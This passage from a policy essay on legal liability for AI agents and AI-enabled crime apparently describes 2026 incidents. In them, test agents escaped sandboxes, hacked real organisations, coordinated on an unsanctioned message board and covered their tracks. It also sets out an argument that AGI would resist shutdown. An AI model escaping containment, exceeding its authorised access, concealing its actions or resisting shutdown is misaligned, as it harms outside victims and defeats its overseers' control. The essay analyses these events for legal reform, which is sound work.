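The manager would be guilty if he had told the agent to break in. Someone who sends a young child to steal a bag commits the theft himself, and courts should have no trouble applying this doctrine to software. A vaguer instruction might also be enough. If he suspected what the agent was doing and told it to leave the details out of its reports, a court might call this wilful blindness. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), that means believing a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so a manager who never thought about the matter isn't wilfully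 blind.

Recklessness in deploying an agent is enough for a conviction only for some crimes. If a hospital consciously ignored a serious risk that its agent would give patients the wrong drugs, and a patient died, prosecutors could charge manslaughter. But the main American computer intrusion offences require intentional access, and recklessness matters only for the damage that follows. So a company that is reckless about whether its agents will break into a hospital's computers may be harder to convict than one whose recklessness kills a patient.

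Employer-style liability has a related weakness because it depends on an employee's guilty mind. American courts have convicted companies of their employees' crimes since *New York Central v. United States* (1909), but when a company uses an AI agent, there is no employee whose guilty mind can be attributed to the company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew. That could help establish a company's knowledge if one engineer knew that a test system was online and another knew that the model would attack anything it could reach, but it wouldn't establish an intention that neither of them had.

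Legislators can drop the mental element from an offense. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a food warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem, not that he had meant to break the law. His fine was $250, and a long prison sentence would be much harder to justify without proof of a mental element.

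Agency law, which determines when one party's acts bind another, works best for contracts. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, points out that American legislation already recognises deals that software makes. When an algorithm errs, the law treats it as an extension of its user, just as a slip of the pen binds the writer. The same reasoning fits the Air Canada chatbot. But because a pen has no intentions, treating the agent as the manager's pen makes the entry into the billing system his act without making it intentional.

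It may also become hard to find the relevant person. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard describes an agent that splits a task among thousands of specialised subagents, after which nobody can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. Better logs would help with this, but even a perfect log can't show intent if no person had any.

### The intrusions of 2026

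On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Semafor reported that the agents were trying to get the answer sheets for a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR found that more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack.

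Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left them online. Two of the organisations didn't know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them. Anthropic took full responsibility and said it had found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive information. Horne's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that a harmful program one model had put online also affected outsiders,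 running on 15 systems before it was removed.

In September Anthropic added a fourth intrusion, from January, that its first search had missed. A separate incident occurred during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions.

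Meta and Google confirmed similar events, which CNN covered in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Governments were also targets. In *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports that at a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley listed attacks on the US Commerce and Education departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Australian government.

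The publicly known damage is modest compared with what a large criminal attack can do. But most of what we know comes from the companies whose models caused the damage, and victims who hadn't noticed an intrusion can't have measured the harm it did.

### Did anyone commit a crime?

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that if they replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incident, the result would read like an indictment with the defendant's own confession in it. His comparison is convincing for the Hugging Face attack, since the agents broke out of a test and, by 葉's account, tried to cover their tracks. If a human attacker had tried to cover his tracks, prosecutors would treat it as evidence that he knew he was doing wrong.

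Ohm's substitution gives a less clear result for Anthropic's incidents. An employee whose boss had told him that every target was simulated could argue, as Morissette did, that he had made an honest mistake. His case would be weaker if he had noticed signs that the targets were real. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted such signs and pursued their tasks recklessly, so a jury might well have rejected the excuse from people who had acted the same way.

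The main American statute on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It isn't clear that a company "accesses" a computer when its agent does, and the required mental state is a bigger obstacle to prosecution. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, cites Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No human at the companies had directed or suggested the attacks. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he wouldn't consider a charge under the current statute.

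Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI governance lawyer, disagrees. He thinks the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do, but that after several incidents that claim is no longer believable.

It is hard to decide whether a company that expects some of its tests to cause intrusions has caused them knowingly. Anthropic's first review found three intrusions in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. If the company repeated the same number of tests without changing anything, and each independently carried that risk, the chance of at least one more intrusion would be about 95%. The company could then be nearly certain that some test would break into a real system, even though any particular test would almost certainly not. Criminal courts usually require knowledge of the particular act. A skyscraper builder, for example, is not guilty of murder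 just because it can be fairly sure that someone will eventually die on one of its sites.

Kajunju's argument fits much better with another old rule, under which an owner who knows that his dog is dangerous is often liable in tort when it bites someone, even if he was careful. Weinstock and his Harvard colleagues Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain also draw on animal law. Farrar explains that they sort AI systems by risk and by whether someone can be held accountable for them. They compare a city's information chatbot to a Pomeranian, and a system that helps to prioritise emergency patients to a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner who can pay.

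Victims of an intrusion may have trouble even in civil court. The CFAA lets them sue for certain losses, including the cost of responding to an attack, but only if somebody violated the statute, so this claim also fails when nobody intended the intrusion. The CFAA also excludes claims for negligent software design. An ordinary negligence claim doesn't require intention, but it generally doesn't cover purely financial loss. If an agent enters a company's system without damaging anything, the company's main loss may be purely financial, namely the cost of paying investigators to confirm that there was no damage.

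### The American dispute over new rules

The Trump administration wanted to rely on existing law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would be more effective than new rules. President Trump said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, the White House's AI task force told companies to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, but didn't specify the consequences for failing to do so.

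Legal experts doubted that existing law could handle such cases. Gabriel Weil argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) that the law must change before AI companies will be held responsible for their systems' conduct. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being legally responsible. The warning is nearly right for intrusions that cause only financial loss, but it is too strong in general, because a company that carelessly lets an agent injure someone can be liable in negligence.

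Ohm was more optimistic about civil law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he thought state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could provide some accountability, and that intent was mainly a problem for criminal law. According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he still proposed strict liability for developers for serious physical injury or death linked to an AI cyber incident, along with a new right for consumers to sue under the CFAA. Unless that right dropped the intent requirement, it would add little to the existing civil claim.

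By October, legislators had several competing proposals.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | On what basis | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senators Hawley and Murphy) | Developers, in civil and criminal law | They lacked reasonable safeguards, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack | Announced on 1 October |
| The same act | Operators, in civil and criminal law | They knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage | Announced on 1 October |
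| CLAIM Act (Representative Trahan) | Developers, in civil law | Their agent caused harm, even if they took reasonable care | Discussion draft, released on 7 October |
| Senate negotiators' draft | AI companies | They breached a new duty of care | Under negotiation in September |

The terms of the Hawley-Murphy bill come from 葉's account. Roll Call had earlier described the plan as liability for "reckless" design and deployment. The difference matters because "should have known" is a negligence standard, and Murphy said executives could face prison. Reports from the same week also disagree about the bill's status. A press release carried by Targeted News Service says the senators "announced" it, LaCasse says they announced plans to introduce it, and Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, says they had introduced it.

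CLAIM, short for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct, was a discussion draft that had not yet been introduced as a bill. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the Senate negotiators' draft would go beyond liability by letting the government block models and overriding state AI laws.

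Other members of Congress preferred to regulate in advance. Semafor describes a bipartisan bill from July that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models at short notice. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes a House bill from September that would create security standards for agents. But most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were reluctant to regulate because they worried about falling behind China.

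Part of the Hawley-Murphy standard would have been easy to apply. A company testing whether a model can hack knows that the model might be able to, so the only dispute would be whether its containment was reasonable. But criminal liability under this standard could make companies less willing to look for incidents. Anthropic found its intrusions by searching its own transcripts, and two of the victims would not otherwise have known about them. A legislature that adopts the standard should at least reduce penalties for companies that search thoroughly and report what they find, and increase them for companies that hide incidents.

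### Objective standards for the people behind agents

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) provide a theory for such reforms. They regard AI systems as agents that create risks but lack intentions. Courts would therefore judge the people and companies that design and use AI agents by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable precautions. Where a law requires intent, a court could presume that the agent intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Their principle is that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

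In the billing example, the power company wouldn't need to prove what anyone at the warehouse was thinking. It could ask whether a reasonable company would have restricted which systems the agent could reach, and whether anyone checked how the agent achieved the savings. If the court instead attributed intent to the agent, the warehouse would be in roughly the position of an employer whose bookkeeper had committed the fraud.

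An objective standard works well for compensation and regulatory fines but less well for prison. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court reversed a man's conviction for making threats because the jury only had to find that a reasonable person would see his posts as threatening. American courts are likely to be as reluctant to imprison an engineer for what a reasonable engineer would have foreseen, unless Congress clearly tells them to. An objective standard also lets off a developer that took every reasonable precaution. Only strict liability, as in the CLAIM draft, would hold that developer responsible.

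### Agents that refuse to break the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers build agents to refuse to break the law, even when the people they work for would benefit. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and break the law for them if they can get away with it. The law would impose duties on agents directly, so that an agent could itself be said to break the law, but this wouldn't require giving agents rights. The paper argues that the case for the requirement is strongest in government. A ruler who wants to do something illegal currently needs officials and soldiers to carry it out, and some of them refuse. Agents that obey every order would remove that check.

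This would prevent harm instead of assigning blame for it afterwards, and it avoids the question of human intent. In the billing example, the agent would recognise that entering the system was illegal and look for savings elsewhere. It would need a way to handle unclear or conflicting laws, but breaking into computers is clearly illegal.

The proposal might not have prevented the 2026 incidents. Anthropic and the UK institute deliberately ran their models without cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do, and a requirement to build law-following agents would probably exempt such tests. An agent built to follow the law can also still break into a real company if it mistakes its surroundings for a simulation. For this approach to work, agents would also have to stop and check when the evidence suggests that their surroundings are real.

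### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that existing law would make conflict between people and artificial general intelligence (AGI) more likely. They use AGI to mean systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work and pursue long-term goals. Existing law would treat an AGI as its developer's property. If its goals differed from the developer's, the developer would want to switch it off or reprogram it, and the AGI would have a reason to resist. Each side would then expect the other to attack.

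Their model is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would do better if they kept the peace than if they both attacked, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. The following payoffs are invented for illustration, with the humans' payoff first.

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans stay peaceful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI stays peaceful, humans get 5 from attacking and 3 from peace. If the AI attacks, they get 1 from attacking and 0 from peace. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for the AI, so both attack and get 1 each.

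Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off. A right not to be switched off wouldn't reliably help either. People couldn't credibly promise to honour it as AI systems became more capable, and it would benefit the AI only by making people worse off. A peace treaty would be unenforceable, because the wronged side might not survive a breach and be able to sue.

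Salib and Goldstein would instead give AGIs the right to make contracts, hold property and bring basic tort claims. Companies already have these rights, although many pursue goals that other people don't share. An AGI could then trade, for example by providing a cancer treatment in return for computing power. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off. Property rights let the AGI keep what it earns, and tort claims stop others from taking it through threats.

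Suppose future trade is worth 4 to each side, as long as both stay peaceful. Mutual peace is then worth 7 to each, more than the 5 from attacking a peaceful opponent. But attacking is still the best response to an attack, because it yields 1 rather than 0. Rights therefore make peace possible without guaranteeing it. Each side should stay peaceful if it thinks the chance of the other doing so is above one in three. If trade were worth 20, a chance of about 5% would be enough.

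Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on people having something to sell. It relies on comparative advantage, which means that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AGI can either earn $1,000 from research or inspect ten compressors, while a person can inspect two. Each inspection costs the AGI $100 in lost research, so it gains by hiring the person for less than $100 per inspection. But an AGI may be able to copy itself. If running another copy costs only $5 an hour, the AGI can do each inspection for 50 cents, and the person can earn at most $1 an hour. Trade at that price gives the AGI very little reason to avoid conflict with people.

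Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, accept that these incentives fail once people have no meaningful comparative advantage left. They also take seriously the worry that rights would help AIs gain power. They reply in part that an AI with property has something to lose, so fines could deter it from buying weapons or improving its own design. This is a good answer to the claim that law could never bind an AI system directly, but it has little bearing on the 2026 intrusions. Identifiable companies owned and ran the agents in those cases, and it would be simpler to fine the companies.

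### Legal personhood and who hides behind it

Full legal personhood would make the agent itself a possible defendant. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could grant AI personhood, since they already treat companies, Indian temples and a New Zealand river as persons. But he argues that they don't have to, and shouldn't for now.

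His main objection is that people could use the new legal person to avoid liability. If a self-driving car were legally responsible for its own crashes, the manufacturer could say that the car should pay, but the car may own nothing. If the warehouse's agent were a legal person with $2,000 in its account, the power company would get only $2,000 of its $30,000, and the warehouse would keep the benefit of the cheaper electricity. Companies already allow investors to limit their losses in this way, but a company consists of people, and courts can sometimes hold them personally liable when they use it for fraud. Friedman's problem of identical copies would also arise if 700 agents carried out an attack together.

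A legislature could avoid the worst of this by keeping the developer and deployer liable when it makes an agent a legal person. The agent's account would then work like compulsory insurance. But the law can require insurance without creating a new legal person, and Chesterman recommends this, along with traceable code and strict duties of oversight. Salib and Goldstein's proposal has the same weakness unless the people behind an AGI remain liable for what it does.

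### When nobody is liable

This failure condition would be met if AI agents repeatedly did serious things that would be crimes for a person, and nobody was liable. The acts have been repeated, since several companies had such incidents within months of each other in 2026. At least one of them, the Hugging Face attack, would almost certainly have led to charges if a person had carried it out. The incidents are weaker evidence of serious harm. They also don't yet show that nobody is liable, because regulators and courts have barely had time to respond, and Anthropic accepted responsibility without being sued.

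The best evidence that existing law is not enough would be a case in which an AI agent caused a large loss, prosecutors dropped the charges because no person had the required intent, and a court dismissed the victim's civil claim. If only the prosecution failed, civil law could still compensate the victim and give companies a reason to be careful. Legislators would then have to decide whether the conduct was bad enough to need a new offence. A series of confidential settlements would be harder to interpret, since companies may pay to avoid publicity even when they would have won.

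Existing law would fail more completely with agents that have no owner. Weinstock and his colleagues call these agents "wolves", meaning high-risk systems that operate without meaningful oversight or anyone identifiable to hold responsible. Examples include agents that earn their own money and create further agents. Farrar describes the Hugging Face attack as one version of this scenario, but the agents in that attack had a known and wealthy owner, OpenAI. Neither negligence nor strict liability would help the victim of an ownerless agent, because there would be nobody to sue. Medieval English communities killed wolves, and the modern equivalent would be to give an authority the power and the technical means to shut such agents down.

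## People who use AI to do harm

A person who deliberately uses AI to commit a crime has the guilty mind that criminal law looks for. A swindler who clones a young man's voice and asks his grandmother for bail money commits fraud, and a man who has a chatbot write threats to his former girlfriend commits harassment. Prosecutors can charge either of them under laws that don't mention AI.

Punishing users is enough only if police can find them, the prospect of punishment deters them, and offences are few enough for police and courts to handle. The harm must also be repairable, since a conviction alone does not restore what the victim lost. AI can make each of these conditions harder to meet, although it sometimes helps the police.

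### When punishing the user falls short

Swindlers can use AI to disguise themselves with cloned voices, and because they no longer need fluent English, they can work from almost anywhere. But a chatbot company's logs can help the police. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors have reviewed the ChatGPT conversations of the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. A human accomplice would rarely leave such a complete record. The police lose this advantage when someone runs a downloaded model on his own computer.

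Punishment deters only people who care what happens to them after the crime. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself, so no sentence could have deterred her. People who have lost touch with reality may be just as hard to deter. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a personalised plan to murder him.

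AI can weaken deterrence by increasing the number of crimes beyond what the police can handle. Suppose a police unit can solve 200 frauds a year, and a conviction costs a swindler the equivalent of $50,000 in fines and lost freedom. If there are 1,000 frauds a year, each carries a 20% chance of punishment and an expected penalty of $10,000, so a fraud that brings in $3,000 isn't worth committing. If AI raises the number to 20,000 and the unit doesn't grow, the chance falls to 1% and the expected penalty to $500, so the same fraud becomes profitable. The damage is smaller if a few people commit most of the frauds, because one arrest then prevents hundreds.

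Sexual deepfakes have already reached a scale that no police force could handle case by case. In late December 2025 the social network X let users edit pictures in one click with its chatbot, Grok, and many used it to undress people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over 11 days. In *Grok floods X with sexualized images* (2026), it estimated that about 3 million of the images were sexualised, or 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The group didn't examine users' instructions, so it couldn't tell how many of these images altered a real person's photograph without consent. Even if one in a hundred did, that would be 30,000 potential complaints from victims in 11 days. X restricted the feature in January, and a change like that applies to every user at once.

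Whether a harm can be repaired also matters. Nobody can remove these images from every phone that has saved them, whereas a bank can refund stolen money.

### When a developer answers for a user's crime

A victim who can't get compensation from the offender may sue the company whose AI system he used. In a negligence case, the company's traditional defense is that the offender's free and criminal choice broke the chain of causation. Courts reject this defense when the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a railway carried a young woman past her station and left her to walk back through an area known to be dangerous, where she was raped. A Virginia court held that the railway could be liable because a careful railway would have expected such an attack.

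Every developer of a popular chatbot can foresee that some users will commit crimes. That general knowledge doesn't make the developer careless towards a particular victim, but a warning about a particular user may. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), OpenAI flagged and banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, after she had repeatedly described gun violence. Employees discussed whether to call the police and decided not to. Victims of the school shooting she later carried out and their families are now suing the company for negligence and for aiding and abetting the attack.

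OpenAI's position is stronger in the Florida State case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. It would be hard for OpenAI to say it could not have known about Tumbler Ridge, where employees had considered the danger eight months before the attack. The argument that it had no duty to warn might still succeed there, because American law doesn't generally require people to protect strangers from someone else, even when they can foresee the harm.

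The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. A therapist has training in judging danger and perhaps a few dozen patients, whereas OpenAI has over a billion users. If OpenAI were liable for every warning it failed to pass on, it would report many people who were writing crime novels or venting. A narrower duty seems reasonable, covering only cases in which the company's staff have reviewed an account and concluded that an attack is likely. It isn't clear that this duty would have covered Van Rootselaar.

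Plaintiffs can avoid the problem by suing over what the chatbot did. Van Rootselaar was using ChatGPT again in the autumn of 2025, and the plaintiffs allege that an update had made violent content easier for her to get. A company that supplies something dangerous owes more care than a bystander who fails to raise the alarm. The company may reply that the chatbot's answers are protected speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a dispute over this defence in another Florida State case. If the answers only repeated facts that anyone could find with a search engine, the plaintiffs will also have trouble proving the attack would have failed without those answers.

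Aiding and abetting is harder to prove than negligence because the helper must knowingly take part in the wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued social media companies that had hosted the group's content. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the same service to everyone, and failing to remove terrorists from it was not enough. A chatbot that answers one person's questions about an attack gives more specific help than those platforms did. But its developer usually doesn't learn of the conversation until later, and what the chatbot "knows" doesn't count as anyone's knowledge.

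Prosecutors face the same difficulty. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the university shooting. In his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, he said that a person who had done what ChatGPT did would face murder charges. He relied on a state law under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime may be treated as a principal. But Florida's courts require the helper to have intended the crime, and nothing made public so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI did. The company denies responsibility and says it gave the police information on its own initiative.

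### Contributory liability after *Cox*

The clearest recent ruling on when a company is liable for its customers' wrongdoing came in a copyright case, *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies sued Cox, an internet provider whose subscribers had illegally downloaded music. Cox had received more than 163,000 notices of infringement and cut off only a handful of subscribers. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

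The Supreme Court threw out the verdict on 25 March 2026. Lower courts had allowed claims for contributory infringement against a company that knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Court held that the company must intend the infringement, and that plaintiffs can prove intent only by showing that the company induced the infringement, for example by advertising its product to pirates, or offered a service tailored to infringement. Knowing that some customers will misuse a general service isn't enough.

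All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but two objected to the reasoning. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, wrote that the Court had needlessly closed off other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting. She also thought that internet providers would now have little reason to act against repeat infringers. This second objection is serious because Congress had offered providers protection from lawsuits in return for policies against repeat infringers, and a company that no longer fears the lawsuits has less need for the protection.

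AI companies soon benefited. The New York Times, the Daily News and the publisher Ziff Davis had claimed that OpenAI materially contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that they gave up this theory after *Cox*. In August the judge dismissed the two newspapers' claims for good and refused to let them bring a new version against Microsoft. Such claims were shaky even before *Cox*. In 2025 a California court dismissed an early version of music publishers' claim against Anthropic because they had alleged only that unidentified users "might" ask Claude for lyrics, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

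Other claims have survived, at least at the early stage when judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a suit by authors against the chipmaker NVIDIA. NVIDIA argued that its toolkit for building language models was as general as an internet connection. But the authors' claim concerned particular scripts in the toolkit that allegedly served only to download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. In May the court let the claim proceed because such a script could be a service tailored to infringement.

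A photographer's claim against Twitter also survived. He had sent over 100 notices about specific pictures, and the company allegedly ignored them all, whereas Cox had made some effort to discourage piracy. This distinction probably won't last, because the Supreme Court held that knowledge of specific infringers wasn't enough to make Cox liable. A better distinction may be that Twitter displayed the pictures on its own site.

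The film studios' suit against Midjourney, which makes an image generator, will probably be the most informative case for AI companies. In July Midjourney cited *Cox* in seeking judgment on the contributory claims, and Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' response that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. An image generator also differs from an internet connection because it makes the picture. If a court decides that Midjourney itself does the copying, the studios won't need to prove that it is responsible for copying by others.

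Together, *Cox* and *Taamneh* make claims based on a company's knowledge of its customers' wrongs much less likely to succeed. *Cox* interprets copyright law and doesn't decide whether OpenAI was negligent towards people in Tumbler Ridge. Negligence, which requires no intent, is now the main way for a victim of a user's crime to hold liable a developer that neither encouraged the crime nor built a tool for it.

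### The user, the shop or the maker

People often compare AI with guns when they argue about who should pay for the harm its users do. Suppose a shop sells 10,000 guns a year, and one buyer commits a shooting that causes $5 million of harm. The law could make the shooter, the shop or the manufacturer liable.

If everyone could pay and bargaining were free, the choice of whom to hold liable would matter little. A liable shop would add about $500 to the price of each gun, or sell only to people with insurance, and insurers would charge risky customers more. A liable manufacturer would charge the shop more, and the shop would pass the increase on to its customers. People who can make contracts with each other can move a cost to whoever can reduce it most cheaply, wherever the law first puts it. Economists call this Coasean bargaining, after Ronald Coase.

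Liability stops working when the liable person can't pay the damages. If a shooter owes $5 million but has only $20,000, his victims are left $4.98 million short, and he can't lose more than that $20,000 however many people he shoots. Requiring gun owners to buy insurance doesn't solve the problem, because someone who steals a gun or plans a murder will ignore the requirement.

The victims are also not party to any contract in the chain. If neither the shop nor the manufacturer were liable, victims would have to pay them to be more careful, but nobody knows in advance that they will be a victim. Liability makes the companies consider people they will never bargain with. This is a good reason to put liability for very large harms on a company that can pay. For smaller harms, such as a $3,000 fraud, it is better to hold the user liable if police can find him, because he decides whether to commit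 the fraud.

But a company that can pay for harm can't always prevent it. The steel company that supplied the gun factory may be richer than the shop, but it can do nothing about shootings except stop selling steel. The 9,999 lawful buyers would also each pay $500 for a crime they didn't commit. And if guns protect some of their neighbours from burglary, nobody pays the shop for that benefit. Large companies can spread the cost of a rare disaster more easily than small ones, so the rule may leave fewer companies in the market.

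The United States has mostly rejected this approach for guns. A 2005 statute blocks most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over crimes committed with their products, with exceptions such as suits against a shop that supplies someone it should know is dangerous. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that manufacturers had aided and abetted unlawful sales by some dealers. So an AI company could cite gun law as a reason to give it immunity too.

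A gun maker loses control of a gun when it leaves the factory, but the developer of a hosted AI model processes every request, can refuse it, and can close the account of someone who keeps trying. This difference matters most for prevention, and it makes the developer more like a shooting range whose staff stand beside each customer. A downloaded model is much closer to a gun. The developer of a hosted model should therefore be liable for serious crimes that it could easily have prevented, but this argument gives much less support to liability for every crime that its model made slightly easier.

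### How much AI adds

A developer's safeguards prevent harm only if users couldn't do the same damage without the model. Researchers call the extra ability a model gives its users "uplift", and the best way to measure it is to give AI to some people, withhold it from others, and compare what the two groups can do.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helped 153 people with little laboratory experience complete tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A random half could use the internet and leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off, and the other half could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

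The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though not by enough to rule out luck, and they generally got further through the steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

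The result still surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. They apparently underestimated how much laboratory work depends on practical skill that is hard to learn from text. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and the models it tested are now well over a year old. It is good evidence against confident claims about what novices could do with AI in 2025, but we can infer little from it about what they or trained biologists can do now.

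The evidence on hacking is newer and more worrying. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes a test on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. No model had finished AISI's earlier network, which was small and weakly defended, until April, when one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests.

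The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network while they attacked it, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the testers intended. The network also had no real users and, unlike most company networks, no cloud services. A criminal using the public version of a model would first have to get past the safeguards, and might then face a security team.

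AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But it gave the models only a goal, which a person can state without any hacking skill. The uplift from a model without safeguards could therefore be very large for someone who can't hack at all. This makes safeguards much more important here than in the biology trial, where people still had to do the physical work themselves.

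### Rules against misuse, and their cost

Legislators have responded most quickly to sexual deepfakes, perhaps because the victims are easy to identify. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, with up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Victims can use this procedure even when nobody can be prosecuted because the image's maker is unknown. Britain went further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which criminalises creating a sexual deepfake of an adult without their consent, or asking someone else to, even if nobody publishes it.

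A 48-hour deadline encourages platforms to remove content before investigating the request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that people would use the procedure to remove lawful content they disliked. A penalty for knowingly false requests and a quick way to restore wrongly removed pictures would reduce that problem without making victims wait.

Customer checks aim to stop misuse before it happens. A 2024 American framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, although President Trump ordered a revision in 2025. Checking these purchases makes sense because even a novice with an excellent AI model needs physical materials. Hacking has no comparable supplier, so the check has to be on access to the model. In February 2026, OpenAI began verifying the identity of security professionals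 who wanted fewer restrictions when using its models for defensive work.

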